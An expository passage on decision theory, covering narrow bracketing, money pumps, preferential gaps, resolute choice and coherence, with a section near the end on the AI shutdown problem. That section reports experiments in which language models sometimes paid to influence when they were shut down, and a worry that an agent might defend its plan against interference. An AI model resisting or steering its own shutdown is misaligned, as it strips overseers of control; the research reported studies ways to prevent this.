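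Suppose Ines is cautious about every gamble, but less so when the prizes are large. She holds two coin flips. One pays €0 or €200, and she would sell it for anything above €70, which is €30 less than it pays on average. The other pays €1,000 or €1,200, and she would sell it for anything above €1,095, only €5 below its average. A buyer offers €71 for the small flip and €1,094 for the large one. Taking each offer separately, she sells the small flip and keeps the large one, which leaves her with an even chance of €1,071 or €1,271. If she had kept the small flip and sold the large one, she would have had an even chance of €1,094 or €1,294, each €23 more.

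The proof works the same way. A gamble's risk premium is its average payout minus the sure sum that the person finds exactly as good. Ines's premium is €30 for the small flip and €5 for the large one, although the large flip is just the small one plus €1,000 and so carries the same risk. Whenever adding a fixed sum changes the premium, someone can offer to buy the gamble with the higher premium for slightly more than its equivalent sure sum, and the other for slightly less than its own. A narrow bracketer accepts the first offer and rejects the second, giving up nearly the higher premium on average to avoid a risk that they could have avoided for just over the lower one. The loss can come as close as one likes to the difference between the two premiums.

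The exception follows from the formula for constant absolute risk aversion, v(x) = a − b·e^(−rx), where x is the change in wealth and b and r are positive. Adding c to every prize multiplies each e^(−rx) by the same number, e^(−rc), so the equivalent sure sum rises by c and the premium doesn't change. Risk-neutral people are safe too, because their premium is always zero. Rabin and Weizsäcker note that economists widely doubt that constant absolute risk aversion describes people best.

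The exception also covers only independent gambles. If the gambles are correlated, any narrow bracketer who is not risk neutral can end up with a dominated combination, because they ignore the correlations. Narrow bracketers also overlook opportunities to hedge, as Zheng and Zhou (2025) note in *Too risky to hedge*. They see a bet that would cancel out a risk they already bear as one more risk, because they judge it alone.

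Rabin and Weizsäcker assume that the person prefers more money to less, can compare any two gambles, and finds some sure sum as good as each gamble. Their basic result does not require expected utility theory. With expected utility, they also show that even a slight tendency to value choices separately is enough to produce a dominated combination. But they prove only that a harmful pair of choices exists. They did not study how often people meet such pairs in ordinary life, or whether anyone wants to set them up and is able to.

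### How common narrow bracketing is

Rabin and Weizsäcker repeated the 1981 experiment with 190 people, mostly students, at University College London. The small stakes were a hundredth of the original amounts, in pounds. They also asked a representative sample of Americans to make hypothetical choices with the original dollar amounts.

| How people saw the choices | Stakes | Chose A and D |
|---|---|---|
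| Laboratory, two decisions | real, up to £10 | 28% |
| Laboratory, two decisions | hypothetical, up to £10 | 34% |
| Laboratory, two decisions | hypothetical, up to £1,000 | 54% |
| Laboratory, four combinations | real, up to £10 | 0% |
| Survey, two decisions | hypothetical, up to $1,000 | 66% |
| Survey, four combinations | hypothetical, up to $1,000 | 6% |

The 28% probably understates how many people bracketed narrowly. Another 40% of that group chose B and D. That pair is not dominated, but a narrow bracketer who likes risk would also choose it. To allow for this, Rabin and Weizsäcker fitted a statistical model to the survey answers and estimated that 89% of people bracket narrowly. The model assumes that everyone has the same attitude to risk, which is surely false, but the estimate hardly changed when they let narrow and broad bracketers have different attitudes. People who were good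 at mathematics were not significantly less likely to make dominated choices.

In another of the survey's problems, though, 29% of people chose the dominated combination even when they saw all four combinations added up, so some dominated choices must have a cause other than judging decisions separately. Rabin and Weizsäcker say they have no good explanation for this result.

A dislike of complicated gambles would give people little reason to choose A and D, because the two combinations are about equally complicated, as *A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk* (2021) points out. It can be rational to treat risks separately if people care about each piece of good or bad news as it arrives. Rabin and Weizsäcker accept that this could justify some narrow bracketing, but not in their experiment, where people learned all the results at the same time.

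These experiments can show that someone is not a broad bracketer, but they cannot show that someone is a narrow one. Ellis and Freeman designed tests that could rule out either. In one of them, people bought imaginary apples and oranges in two shops and earned real money according to a formula that rewarded having plenty of both:

pay = 2/5 × (√apples + √oranges)²

In one round, a shopper had 30 tokens for a shop where each fruit cost 3, and 24 tokens for a shop where an apple cost 3 and an orange 2. A narrow bracketer, who treats each shop as the only one, will buy 5 apples and 5 oranges in the first and 4 apples and 6 oranges in the second. That total of 9 apples and 11 oranges earns $15.96. Buying only apples in the first shop and only oranges in the second gives 10 apples and 12 oranges, which earns $17.56. The narrow bracketer ends up with less of both fruits, just as Alice did after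 her trades, even though each basket is the best available in its shop.

Ellis and Freeman gave people a table of payments, and 91% of purchases earned the maximum when there was only one shop (*Revealing Choice Bracketing*, appendix), so the formula itself was not the obstacle. Across this experiment and two others, on investing and on dividing money between strangers, the choices of 40–43% of people fitted narrow bracketing and those of 0–15% fitted broad bracketing, allowing for small errors. Many people fitted neither, but when Ellis and Freeman assigned each person to the model that best predicted their choices, 73% were classified as narrow bracketers, 14% as broad bracketers and 5% as something in between.

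### Two prices for the same thing

Gambles are only one case. Fallucchi and Kaufmann prove in *Arbitraging Narrow Bracketers* that narrow and broad bracketing lead to different choices exactly when a person will pay more for something in one choice than in another. Someone else can then profit through arbitrage, by selling it to that person in the first choice and buying it back for less in the second.

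Suppose a free morning or a free afternoon alone is worth €20 to Ines, but a whole free day is worth €60 because she can go to the sea. Once she has the morning, the afternoon is worth another €40. If she is offered the morning and the afternoon at €25 each and judges each offer separately, she turns both down and misses a €60 day that would have cost €50. Bracketing would make no difference if the value of a combination were always the sum of the values of its parts, M(X + Y) = M(X) + M(Y). The exception for constant absolute risk aversion is a special case of this rule.

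In *Narrow Bracketing in Work Choices*, an earlier version of the paper, Fallucchi and Kaufmann (2021) tested the idea on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. The workers did the tedious task of turning strings of twelve letters into numbers. One group chose between doing 15 strings for $6 and 30 strings for a larger total payment. Another group faced the same totals in a different form. They had to do 15 strings for $2, and chose between no extra strings for an extra $4 and 15 extra strings for a larger extra payment.

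On average, workers who saw totals wanted at least $2.88 for the additional 15 strings, while those who saw extras wanted only $2.07. A third group saw the extras but had no compulsory strings, so the extra 15 would be their first. They wanted $2.31, which was not significantly different from $2.07. Workers who saw extras seem to have priced the additional work as if the compulsory work did not exist. When the choice was between 30 and 45 strings in total, the gap was smaller, with workers who saw totals wanting $2.99 and those who saw extras wanting $2.70.

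Fallucchi and Kaufmann conclude that this was a mistake rather than a sensible way to save effort, since the workers only had to add 15 to 15 and $2 to the payment on offer. Telling workers that the extra strings would come "after" the compulsory ones raised the price they asked only slightly. However, the experiment did not make money from anyone. Each version was shown to different workers, so the 81 cents is a difference between group averages, and the analysis left out the roughly one in four answers that contradicted themselves.

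Commitments can also lead a person to put two prices on the same thing, as Ines did with an hour of her time. Marek, a piano teacher, has two such commitments. If a pupil's parent asks for an extra lesson, he gives up an hour of free time for $15. If he is behind with his own practice before a concert, he pays $25 for an hour of help with his chores. One parent books an extra lesson every week and also sells him an hour of help with his chores. Marek ends each week with as much free time as before and $10 less, or $520 less after a year. Neither commitment is foolish, and he might never notice the loss, because he records the income under teaching and the expense under concert preparation.

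As with any money pump, the parent needs the means and the knowledge to exploit Marek, which here means being able to trade with him in both settings and knowing both rates. A parent who can book lessons but can't offer help gets only a cheap lesson, and learning that Marek will pay $25 before a concert takes a closer acquaintance than learning that he charges $15. Marek must also fail to connect the two trades, because if he compares them, he will see that he is paying $10 a week for nothing.

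The exploiter also has to connect the two settings, and people often fail to do this even for their own benefit. *Arbitrage Or Narrow Bracketing* describes an experiment in which people divided cash between different dates. They could have profited from the difference between the experiment's interest rates and market rates, and instant bank transfers made this easy, but the evidence suggests they did not.

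The hours must also be interchangeable. Fallucchi and Kaufmann note that an hour of work on one day is not the same as an hour on another day or at another task. If a free hour is worth $12 to Marek on an ordinary Tuesday and $40 on the eve of a concert, both trades are good for him, so his having two rates isn't evidence of a mistake by itself.

If the hours are interchangeable, it matters which of Marek's two rates is higher. If he demanded $25 to give up an hour and would pay at most $15 to get one back, the parent could not exploit him. He could still make a dominated choice. If he refused $20 for a lesson and refused an hour of help at $18 in the same week, he would pass up $2 that he could have had with no loss of time.

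### Consistency without an exploiter

Marek would lose the same $10 a week if the parent and the helper were two people who had never met. Many philosophers hold that clashing commitments are a defect even when they cause no loss.

Michael Bratman, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), argues that a person's intentions should fit together into one plan. Fullhart and Martinez (2023), in *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability*, credit him with a weak and a strong form of this demand. The weak form forbids intentions that logically contradict each other, such as intending to go and intending not to go. The strong form requires that a person could carry out all their intentions if their beliefs are true. Ines violates the strong form if she takes on the weekend job from her returning client, still intends to keep Sunday free, and believes she can't do both. Bratman defends the demand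 on practical grounds. People have little time to deliberate, so they make some decisions in advance and build on them, and they can't rely on a plan in this way if they can't carry it out.

In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Christine Korsgaard argues that a movement is a person's own action only if it comes from the person as a whole, not from whichever impulse is strongest. Following Plato, she compares a person to a city, which can act only if it has a constitution that settles how it makes decisions. If she is right, agents need some way of resolving conflicts between their commitments. But a constitution can resolve conflicts by a procedure, without setting a price. Marek could act in a unified way by deciding that concert practice always comes before extra lessons, even if he had no view on how many dollars an hour is worth.

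Under Fullhart and Martinez's general test, a set of attitudes is coherent if there is a logically possible world in which all of them are satisfied and the person still has exactly those attitudes. A belief is satisfied if it is true, and an intention is satisfied if the person carries it out. Ines's weekend plans fail the test because there is no possible world in which she finishes the work, has Sunday free and is right that she can't have both. Because the person's attitudes must stay the same, the test also covers incoherence that comes from lacking an attitude. Suppose someone intends to officiate at a wedding and believes this requires intending now to get ordained, but has no such intention. Their attitudes fail the test because they could all be satisfied only if the person formed a new intention.

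They prefer this test to Worsnip's account, which rests on people's tendency to give up attitudes they can see clashing. In their view, people give up these attitudes because they realise that the attitudes conflict, so the tendency cannot explain what the conflict is.

The test also works for circular preferences, without a money pump. If preferring one thing to another involves believing that it is better, Ines's circle of pizza toppings commits her to three beliefs that cannot all be true. For degrees of belief, Fullhart and Martinez use accuracy instead of truth, so they don't need a Dutch book. Ines's 60% for heads and 70% for tails are less accurate than 45% and 55% would be however the coin lands, if we measure inaccuracy by adding the squared distances from the truth. If it lands heads, her inaccuracy is 0.65, compared with 0.605 for the alternative. If it lands tails, the figures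 are 0.45 and 0.405.

Conflicting desires usually pass the test. Someone at a party may want to leave because they need sleep and want to stay because they are having fun. Fullhart and Martinez count these desires as coherent because in some possible world the person gets plenty of both sleep and fun, even if they can't satisfy both desires tonight. Commitments can be like this too, and when they are, an occasional clash is no reason to give one up for good.

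Whether Marek passes the test depends on how we describe his commitments. If they are only rules about what to do when a parent calls or a concert approaches, he can follow both, and he passes. If they express judgements about what an hour is worth, and those judgements are supposed to hold in both settings, he prefers $15 to an hour, an hour to $25, and $25 to $15. These preferences form a circle, so he fails. The demand for coherence therefore applies to him only under the second description.

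Niko Kolodny doubts that we have any reason to be consistent for its own sake. In *Why Be Rational?* (2005) and later papers, he argues that when someone's attitudes clash, the real fault is usually a mistake about the reasons for at least one of them. His doubt has some force here, because Marek could become perfectly consistent by pricing every hour at $2, and he would then give up his evenings for almost nothing. Consistency alone does not determine which rate he should change. But Kolodny's objection does not undermine the argument from loss, since Marek has an ordinary reason to stop paying $10 a week for nothing.

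### How much unity this requires

These arguments support one rate of exchange across settings. If Marek can trade the same hours for money as a teacher and as a performer, he should value them at the same rate in both roles. Any single rate from $15 to $25 would stop the weekly loss. He could also avoid exploitation without a single rate, as long as he never paid more for an hour than he would accept for one.

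One rate is far from a complete ranking of world states, as it was for Alice and her fruit. Marek can have a rate for ordinary hours but no view on how much money would make up for missing his daughter's wedding, or on whether a world with more concerts would be better than one with more piano pupils. Rabin and Weizsäcker's theorem cannot fill these gaps, because it assumes that the person can compare any two gambles.

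A complete ranking is also not enough to prevent the losses. The narrow bracketer in the theorem already has one, and that ranking may satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory. Rabin and Weizsäcker point this out, citing the economist Peter Wakker's observation that obeying von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms in each separate choice does not guarantee the rationality people associate with them. The agent also has to apply its ranking to the combined outcome of its choices. An agent that merged all its goals into one utility function but applied it to one choice at a time could still choose A and D.

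People can rarely judge all their commitments together, since even twenty yes-or-no choices can combine in more than a million ways. The defence that narrow bracketing saves effort fails when the sum is 15 plus 15, but it is much better in ordinary life. People can also judge just some of their commitments together. Ke and Zhang (2026), in *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk*, model people who sort their sources of income into groups and judge risks together only within each group. They show that larger groups make it easier to avoid dominated combinations. Marek could review his teaching and his concert expenses together, without including his other commitments.

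The theorems about bracketing also make an assumption about what counts as a total. Rabin and Weizsäcker add up money, and Fallucchi and Kaufmann assume that people care only about the sum of what they get from all their choices. Marek, like Ines, may also care about having done someone a favor. He can take that into account and still judge his commitments together, but he is then ranking outcomes by what he did and for whom, as well as by how much time and money he has at the end of the week.

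## The view that a consistent plan is enough

Ines paid a penny for a mushroom slice she could have kept for free, because she couldn't trust herself to refuse the pineapple later. If she had decided at the start to turn down all three offers, and stuck to that, she would have lost nothing.

Philosophers use the term "resolute choice" for adopting a plan and carrying it out at later steps, even where the agent might choose differently if it decided afresh. Edward McClennen introduced the idea in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). If resolute choice is rational, an agent can avoid sure losses by planning, without the single ranking that step 2 of the argument requires.

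### Sticking to the plan

The plan becomes hard to follow at the third fork, where the exploiter offers Ines pineapple for her mushroom. She prefers pineapple, and refusing it gains her nothing, because her penny is already safe. Critics say a rational agent would abandon the plan here. If Ines can foresee that she will abandon it, she can't count on it at the first fork, so she pays the penny after all. The pump for independence raises the same problem. Once the coin has landed tails, the plan requires her to keep a 90% gamble when she would rather have the certain million.

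Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, describes this as a dilemma. A commitment seems redundant if the agent prefers what it has committed to, and irrational if it doesn't. Andreou answers that some benefits are available only to people who can follow through on an option they don't prefer at the time. Someone saving for retirement may prefer, every month, to spend a little now and leave the saving to later months, since one month's contribution makes almost no difference. If they act on that preference every month, they save nothing, which they always consider worse than saving throughout. A bank transfer they can't cancel would also solve the problem, but Andreou argues that a rational agent may not need such devices.

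Andreou discusses two main defences of resoluteness. One is that it can be rational not to reopen a settled question. The other is that we can judge ways of deliberating by their results and follow the best one, even when it recommends something we don't prefer. A critic can accept the second point and still reply that being a resolute person is beneficial even if each refusal is irrational. Gustafsson assumes in his money pumps that only the options still open to an agent matter, which rules out resoluteness.

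Resolute choice also fails to settle which plan Ines should adopt when her preferences are circular. Whichever topping she plans to end up with, she would rather have another. Preferential gaps are a much easier case, because an agent with gaps can stick to a plan without ever choosing something it likes less.

### The pump against preferential gaps

Suppose Ines owns a Fabergé egg and has a dollar, and a dealer has found her lost wedding album. She prefers the egg and the dollar to the egg alone. She has a preferential gap between the egg and the album, and the gap remains when the dollar is added to the egg. The dealer tells her in advance that he will make two offers.

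1. He offers the album for the egg and the dollar. She doesn't prefer what she has, so she may accept.
2. He then offers the egg for the album. She doesn't prefer the album, so she may accept again.

If she accepts both offers, she has her egg back and is a dollar poorer. She has made a dominated choice without ever choosing something she liked less than the available alternative.

But nothing forces her to do so. In the three-fork tree, Ines's preferences required her to pay, whereas here she could keep the egg and the dollar, or swap once and keep the album. Gustafsson, who credits this pump to the philosopher Ruth Chang, calls it "non-forcing" and admits it is an implausible way to exploit anyone. If Ines stops after the first swap, the dealer has traded an album for an egg and a dollar, which he may not have wanted to do.

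Gustafsson still thinks the pump counts against her preferences. He argues that if a series of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, at least one of the choices must be irrational. A rule that forbade the whole series but neither of the swaps could not guide Ines, because she never chooses the whole series at once. If neither swap is irrational, her preferences must be. Gustafsson derives a rule of caution partly from this principle and uses it to build another pump against gaps, the Precaution Money Pump.

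One can accept the principle and still defend her preferences by saying that the second swap is irrational, given that she has already made the first.

### A rule about options already turned down

One policy that does this comes from Thornley, whose audit of the theorems found that none of them rules out gaps. Under this policy, the agent never chooses an option that it likes strictly less than one it has already turned down. When Ines accepts the album, she turns down the egg plus the dollar. She likes the egg alone strictly less than that, so she refuses the second swap and keeps the album.

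This is no loss by her own standards, since she doesn't prefer the egg to the album. The plan only settles a choice that her preferences left open. Thornley proves that this always holds if the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows in advance which trades it will be offered, and can reason by backward induction.

Suppose Ines can take X now or go on to a later choice between Y and Z, and she goes on. The policy could make her act against her preferences only if it forbade Y, because she prefers X to Y, and left her with Z, although she prefers Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, she also prefers X to Z, so both later options are worse than X. She knew what the later options would be, so she could see by backward induction that going on would leave her with something worse than X. She would therefore have taken X at the start, so this case cannot arise. The same reasoning extends to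 longer series of trades.

The policy protects Ines if her preferences only have gaps, but the proof fails if they are circular. Suppose she has turned down mushroom and must now choose between onion and pineapple. Turning down mushroom was not obviously a mistake, because she prefers pineapple to mushroom. But she also prefers mushroom to onion, so the policy forbids onion and leaves her with pineapple, even though she prefers onion to pineapple.

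The policy also requires memory. Imagine two people with the same preferences, each choosing between the album and the egg. One gave up the egg and a dollar for the album, so under the policy she must keep it. The other found the album in an attic and may take either. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a question posted online about Gustafsson's book, objects that such arguments leave out memory without giving a reason. This is slightly unfair to Gustafsson, whose agents may remember everything, but he thinks the past should not affect which of the remaining options they choose. Thornley replies that this may matter for whether a choice is rational, but not for whether someone can build a machine that makes a plan and sticks to it.

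It is harder to say how far back the memory should go. If Ines turned down a €500 job last spring, the policy, read literally, would stop her from taking a €400 job today, which it should not do. The proof avoids this result by treating all the offers she will ever get as one series that she knows in advance, which no real agent does.

### Gains from a contract

A simpler way to avoid a loss from the dealer's two offers is to trade only for something one strictly prefers. Ines would then refuse the album and keep her egg and dollar. But this rule fails if the offers come in another order. Suppose she starts with only the egg, and the dealer offers first to give her the album for it, then to give her the egg and a dollar for the album. She would refuse the first swap and never get the dollar.

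In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) use losses of this kind to make a general argument against gaps. They treat an agent with gaps as a committee of subagents, each with its own complete ranking and a veto over every trade. One part of Ines would rank the album first and another the egg, and she would trade only when both parts gained. Wentworth had earlier argued that such a committee wastes nothing. He changed his mind after Nate Soares, another AI researcher, pointed out that the subagents can sign contracts with each other.

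In their example, John and David share a pizza and may get offers to change its topping. The topping changes only if both of them prefer the new one. These are their utilities:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John ranks anchovy last and David ranks it first. John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. So they can never get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, although both would prefer that result.

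Suppose that on 40 evenings John and David have mushroom and can change to anchovy, and on 20 evenings they have anchovy and can change to pepperoni. With both vetoes in force, they eat 40 mushroom pizzas and 20 anchovy, worth a total of 100 to each of them. If both gave up their vetoes, they would eat 40 anchovy pizzas and 20 pepperoni. David's total would rise to 160, but John's would stay at 100, so John has no reason to agree.

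Wentworth and Lorell propose randomising the contract. David gives up his veto, and a coin toss at the signing decides whether John gives up his too. On average they eat 20 mushroom pizzas, 20 anchovy and 20 pepperoni, worth 120 to each of them. They eat as much anchovy as before, but pepperoni replaces 20 of the mushroom pizzas. The gain holds only on average, because David's total falls to 80 if John keeps his veto.

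The contract gives the committee a complete ranking. John and David now act as if they scored each topping by doubling John's utility and adding David's, which gives mushroom 5, anchovy 5 and pepperoni 8. On these scores, mushroom and anchovy tie, so they can flip a coin to decide whether to change from mushroom to anchovy, but they should always change from anchovy to pepperoni.

Wentworth and Lorell claim that a contract like this is available whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has no preference between a third option and either of them. Ines's preferences about the egg, the egg with the dollar, and the album fit this pattern. Preferences without this pattern already fit a utility function. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with gaps in its preferences has an incentive to fill them, and that its preferences are stable only once they fit a utility function.

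They call the argument a sketch and acknowledge several conditions:

- John and David ignore future offers when they trade, yet look ahead when they sign the contract. This makes sense if a designer or a training process sets the preferences of something that then acts short-sightedly.
- They expect the same offers. If they didn't, there might be no odds that both found attractive, although they could perhaps bet on their disagreement.
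- The value of holding a topping doesn't change. In practice it may depend on what they can still swap it for, so the contract may have to lay down a policy instead of a fixed ranking.
- Every trade in the contract has some chance of coming up.

A commenter adds that the trades must be reversible and repeated. John and David can average their gains over 60 pizzas, but neither would sign a contract under which one of them might die so that the other could live. Many commitments are closer to that contract, since nobody can undo a broken promise.

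### When the agent doesn't know what is coming

Thornley replied in the comments that the loss comes from the veto rule, not from the gaps. He proposed a different rule, which he named Caprice after a similar one by the philosopher Brian Weatherson. Under Caprice, the agent rules out any series of trades if another available series would do at least as well by all its utility functions and better by at least one. It then picks arbitrarily among the rest. If Ines knows that she can swap the egg for the album and then the album for the egg and a dollar, Caprice forbids her to keep the egg without trading, and a contract would give her no further benefit.

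If she doesn't know about the second offer, she may keep the egg and miss the dollar. But then she is like someone who didn't buy a lottery ticket that would have won. She doesn't know what she missed, so the loss gives her no reason to change her preferences.

Wentworth answered that this leaves out the ordinary case, in which an agent thinks ahead without knowing exactly which offers will come. He suspects that rules like Caprice work because small decision trees are a poor model of the world. Thornley responds by treating the uncertain future as a gamble. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the dealer will follow his first offer by offering the egg and a dollar, which Ines would accept with probability p. If she swaps the egg for the album now, she has a 0.5p chance of ending up with the egg and the dollar, and otherwise she keeps the album. If she prefers this gamble to the egg, she swaps.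 If she has no preference between them, neither choice is dominated.

A rule that tells her to prefer whatever is sometimes better and never worse leads to a circle. One might use that rule to object that she should always swap. If p is 1, swapping gets her something better than the egg half the time and the album the other half, and she doesn't consider the album worse than the egg. The circle arises with these three tickets, which work like the coffee tickets but with gaps in place of ties.

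| Roll | First ticket | Second ticket | Third ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | egg and dollar | egg | album |
| 3 or 4 | album | egg and dollar | egg |
| 5 or 6 | egg | album | egg and dollar |

The rule makes Ines prefer the first ticket to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Every ticket gives her the same chance of each prize, so she has good reason to reject the rule.

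Planning can therefore still work when the agent is uncertain about future trades, as long as it can assign probabilities to them. But it takes much more work, because the agent has to compare whole policies for handling offers that may never arrive. Thornley accepts that a far-sighted designer setting up a short-sighted agent might do better by filling some of the gaps in the agent's preferences, but he points out that the designer could also choose to leave them.

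### Whether the gaps survive

Wentworth also suspected that Caprice gradually fills the gaps in an agent's preferences. Each time the agent chooses between two options without preferring either, the choice restricts what it may do later, much as a new preference would. Thornley agreed that an agent's preferences might become complete after a wide enough range of choices, though this could take very long or never happen. He also conceded that an agent with a gap has no particular reason to preserve it. If Ines came to prefer the album to the egg, she would choose the album, and that choice is acceptable by her present standards.

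Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, formalizes this worry as "trammelling". Petersen's rule is close to Thornley's. At each choice, the agent may pick any plan it now finds acceptable, provided that no other plan it now finds acceptable beat it at an earlier point. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain, even when chance affects what happens. The result requires only that the agent's preferences and ties never form a circle containing a strict preference, which is a weaker condition than full transitivity. The rule also never requires the agent to choose something it likes less.

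Petersen argues that an agent that knows the possible trades avoids trammelling, in which repeated choices shrink the set of options the agent is free to pick. Suppose a mule cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once it starts walking, an observer can predict where it will end up, but it was free to go either way. Similarly, Ines might take the egg over the album on Monday, and on Tuesday take another album over another egg with a dollar. No single ranking fits both choices unless it places an egg with a dollar no higher than an egg alone.

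Some trammelling occurs when the agent meets trades it had never considered. Suppose Ines gives up the egg and the dollar for the album, expecting no further offers, and the dealer then offers her the egg back for the album. The rule makes her keep the album, as if she preferred it. Petersen proves a limit on this effect. Suppose the options fall into groups, and the agent can compare any two options in the same group but no two from different groups. Then at least as many options stay open as there are groups, however many trades come up. Ines could always choose between the best egg on offer and the best album.

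This limit assumes that the options fall into such groups, and most people's don't. Ines can compare the egg with the egg plus a million dollars, and she would surely take the egg plus a million over the album. The theorem's assumption then implies that she can compare the egg with the album, but she can't. The limit therefore applies only when no improvement to either option would make the two comparable.

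Wentworth objected in the comments that Petersen's rule merely moves the trammelling to the start, because once the agent picks a plan, it behaves as if it had complete preferences. That could include defending the plan against anyone who tries to interfere. Petersen replied that one series of choices doesn't reveal a complete ranking, since the agent might choose differently if it faced the same options again. Both points seem right. An observer may be unable to tell an agent with gaps in its preferences from one without them by watching a single series of choices, and for some purposes a single series is all that matters.

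### Agents with gaps by design

Wentworth had in mind the shutdown problem, the task of designing an AI agent that shuts down when asked, doesn't try to prevent or cause the request, and otherwise does its work well. A complete ranking makes this difficult. Suppose an agent is indifferent between stopping today and running until tomorrow. One more coin to collect tomorrow would then give it a reason to resist stopping today. If the agent instead had a preferential gap between the two options, it would still have no preference between them after the coin was added.

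Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is everything the agent does and everything that happens to it until someone shuts it down. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. It behaves roughly like a person who is certain they cannot change when they will die. Thornley answers the money pump with resolute choice, which he thinks designers can train into the agent.

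He and his colleagues first tested the training method on simple agents that collect coins in small grids, as Thornley and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*. In each grid, the agent can press a button that delays its shutdown. The agent goes through the same grid many times, and on its i-th run it gets this reward for a coin of value c:

reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

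Here a is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, m is the most it could have collected in a run of that length, and λ is a constant below 1. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, repeating the first run's length on the second run multiplies the reward by about 0.95, and switching multiplies it by about 1.05. During training, the agent can't see or remember which lengths it chose in earlier runs, so it can't cycle through them and learns to choose at random. Thornley's policy against money pumps, by contrast, needs memory within a run.

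Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to larger neural networks and to language models. They measured neutrality, which is how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the available lengths, and usefulness, which is the share of the available coins it collects given the length it chose. In grids they had not seen, the two kinds of coin-collecting agent scored about 0.75 on both measures. They were 11% and 18% more useful than agents with ordinary training. A language model that answered questions about such grids scored 1.0 for usefulness and 0.96 for neutrality.

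A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* adds a test in which language models could pay to influence when shutdown happens. The training cut the average probability of paying from 0.62 to 0.30 in a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 in a Llama model, but an agent with a real gap between lengths would never pay. These experiments show that training can produce something like a gap in simple settings, but they don't test whether an agent would keep it through a series of trades like the dealer's.

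The gaps can also make the agent collect less. In one of Cullen and colleagues' grids, the agent can reach a coin worth 2 before shutdown, or press the button and reach a coin worth 4. An ordinary agent always presses the button and collects 4. A perfectly neutral one presses it half the time and collects 3 on average, yet it gets the maximum score for usefulness because it always collects the best coin for the run length it chose. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that longer runs are often better because the agent can do more good in them, and that the loss has no upper limit. If the second coin were worth 100, the neutral agent would average 51 rather than 100. This is a loss for the people who wanted the coins, but not by the agent's own standards, since it has no preference between short and long runs.

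Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that an AI assistant must allow for gaps in the preferences of the people it learns from. Someone who has to choose between two things they can't compare may choose differently each time, and an assistant that assumes complete preferences will mistake this for irrationality. For shutdown itself, they instead give an instruction to shut down strict priority over any amount of success at the task. This breaks the continuity axiom, but no known money pump exploits that.

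## The view that commitments need not become preferences about world states

Ines has promised a client to put a finished translation through his letterbox on Friday. He is away until Tuesday. On Friday morning, a neighbour offers her €20 to borrow her car until Monday, and without the car she can't deliver in time. Whatever she decides, the client will find the same translation on Tuesday and pay the same fee, and nobody else will know which day she delivered it.

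If Ines ranks only the world states she could be in on Tuesday, she should lend the car, since the only difference will be that she is €20 richer. If she also cares about keeping her promise, she can refuse. She then gives up €20 for something she values more, which is not a mistake. The money pumps give her no reason to lend the car. Only step 3 gives her one, because it requires her to turn the promise into a preference about how things stand afterwards.

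Counting her memory of having broken the promise as part of the world state doesn't capture what someone who keeps promises wants, because a false memory of a Friday delivery would satisfy her just as well as a real one. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2019) gives a similar example from his colleague Rohin Shah. A musician wants to play a great song from beginning to end, and would not be content to play the last note while wrongly believing that she had played the rest. Ngo's own example is a writer who hopes that at least one person will read her book each year for the next thousand years. No single moment contains enough information to settle whether she has succeeded, because the records of earlier readers may have been lost or forged.

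### Paying to end up where you started

Whether Ines made a mistake by paying the cook a penny for a round of pizza swaps depends on what she wants, as the AI researcher Steven Byrnes points out in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*. Suppose a diner has no preference about pizza but loves making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen. Each penny buys him another trip. He ends up with the original pizza and a few cents less, but he has been entertained. An onlooker would see the same swaps and payments as in Ines's case, yet this diner has lost nothing he cares about.

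The point doesn't depend on the diner being unpleasant. AI Impacts gives an everyday example, in which someone pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home. Ngo discusses Yudkowsky's example of a traveller who takes three $50 taxi rides around San Francisco. She has wasted $150 if she wanted to be in whichever city she liked best, but if she enjoys a day on the road, she got what she paid for.

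An agent who loses money can't always escape criticism by telling a story of this kind, because such stories have implications we can sometimes check. If the diner would pay just as readily when a conveyor belt brought the pizza, he was not paying for the waiter's trouble. So we can sometimes find out whether a circular series of trades was a mistake, but only by learning what the agent cares about.

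### Any behaviour maximises something

Any behaviour fits some utility function over histories, a point that Byrnes credits to a 2018 essay by Shah.

The proof is a short construction. Take any agent and write down what it would do after every possible history. Then, for each history h and action a, set

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would do a after h, and 0 otherwise,

and add up the scores over all the steps. The agent scores 1 every time, and no other way of behaving can beat that. Suppose the cook makes three offers and Ines accepts them all. The function built from her behaviour gives her 3 points, gives 2 to someone who refuses once, and gives 0 to someone who refuses every time. If we build the function from the behaviour of the person who refuses every time, the scores reverse. (The construction needs a repair where an agent can prolong the game. Ines might then gain by departing from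 her usual behaviour once, to get more offers and more points. To prevent this, the score has to stay at 0 after the first departure.)

*Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will* points out that even a robot that only twitches maximises a utility function of this kind. The function doesn't explain or help predict the twitching, because one must already know what the robot will do to write the function down.

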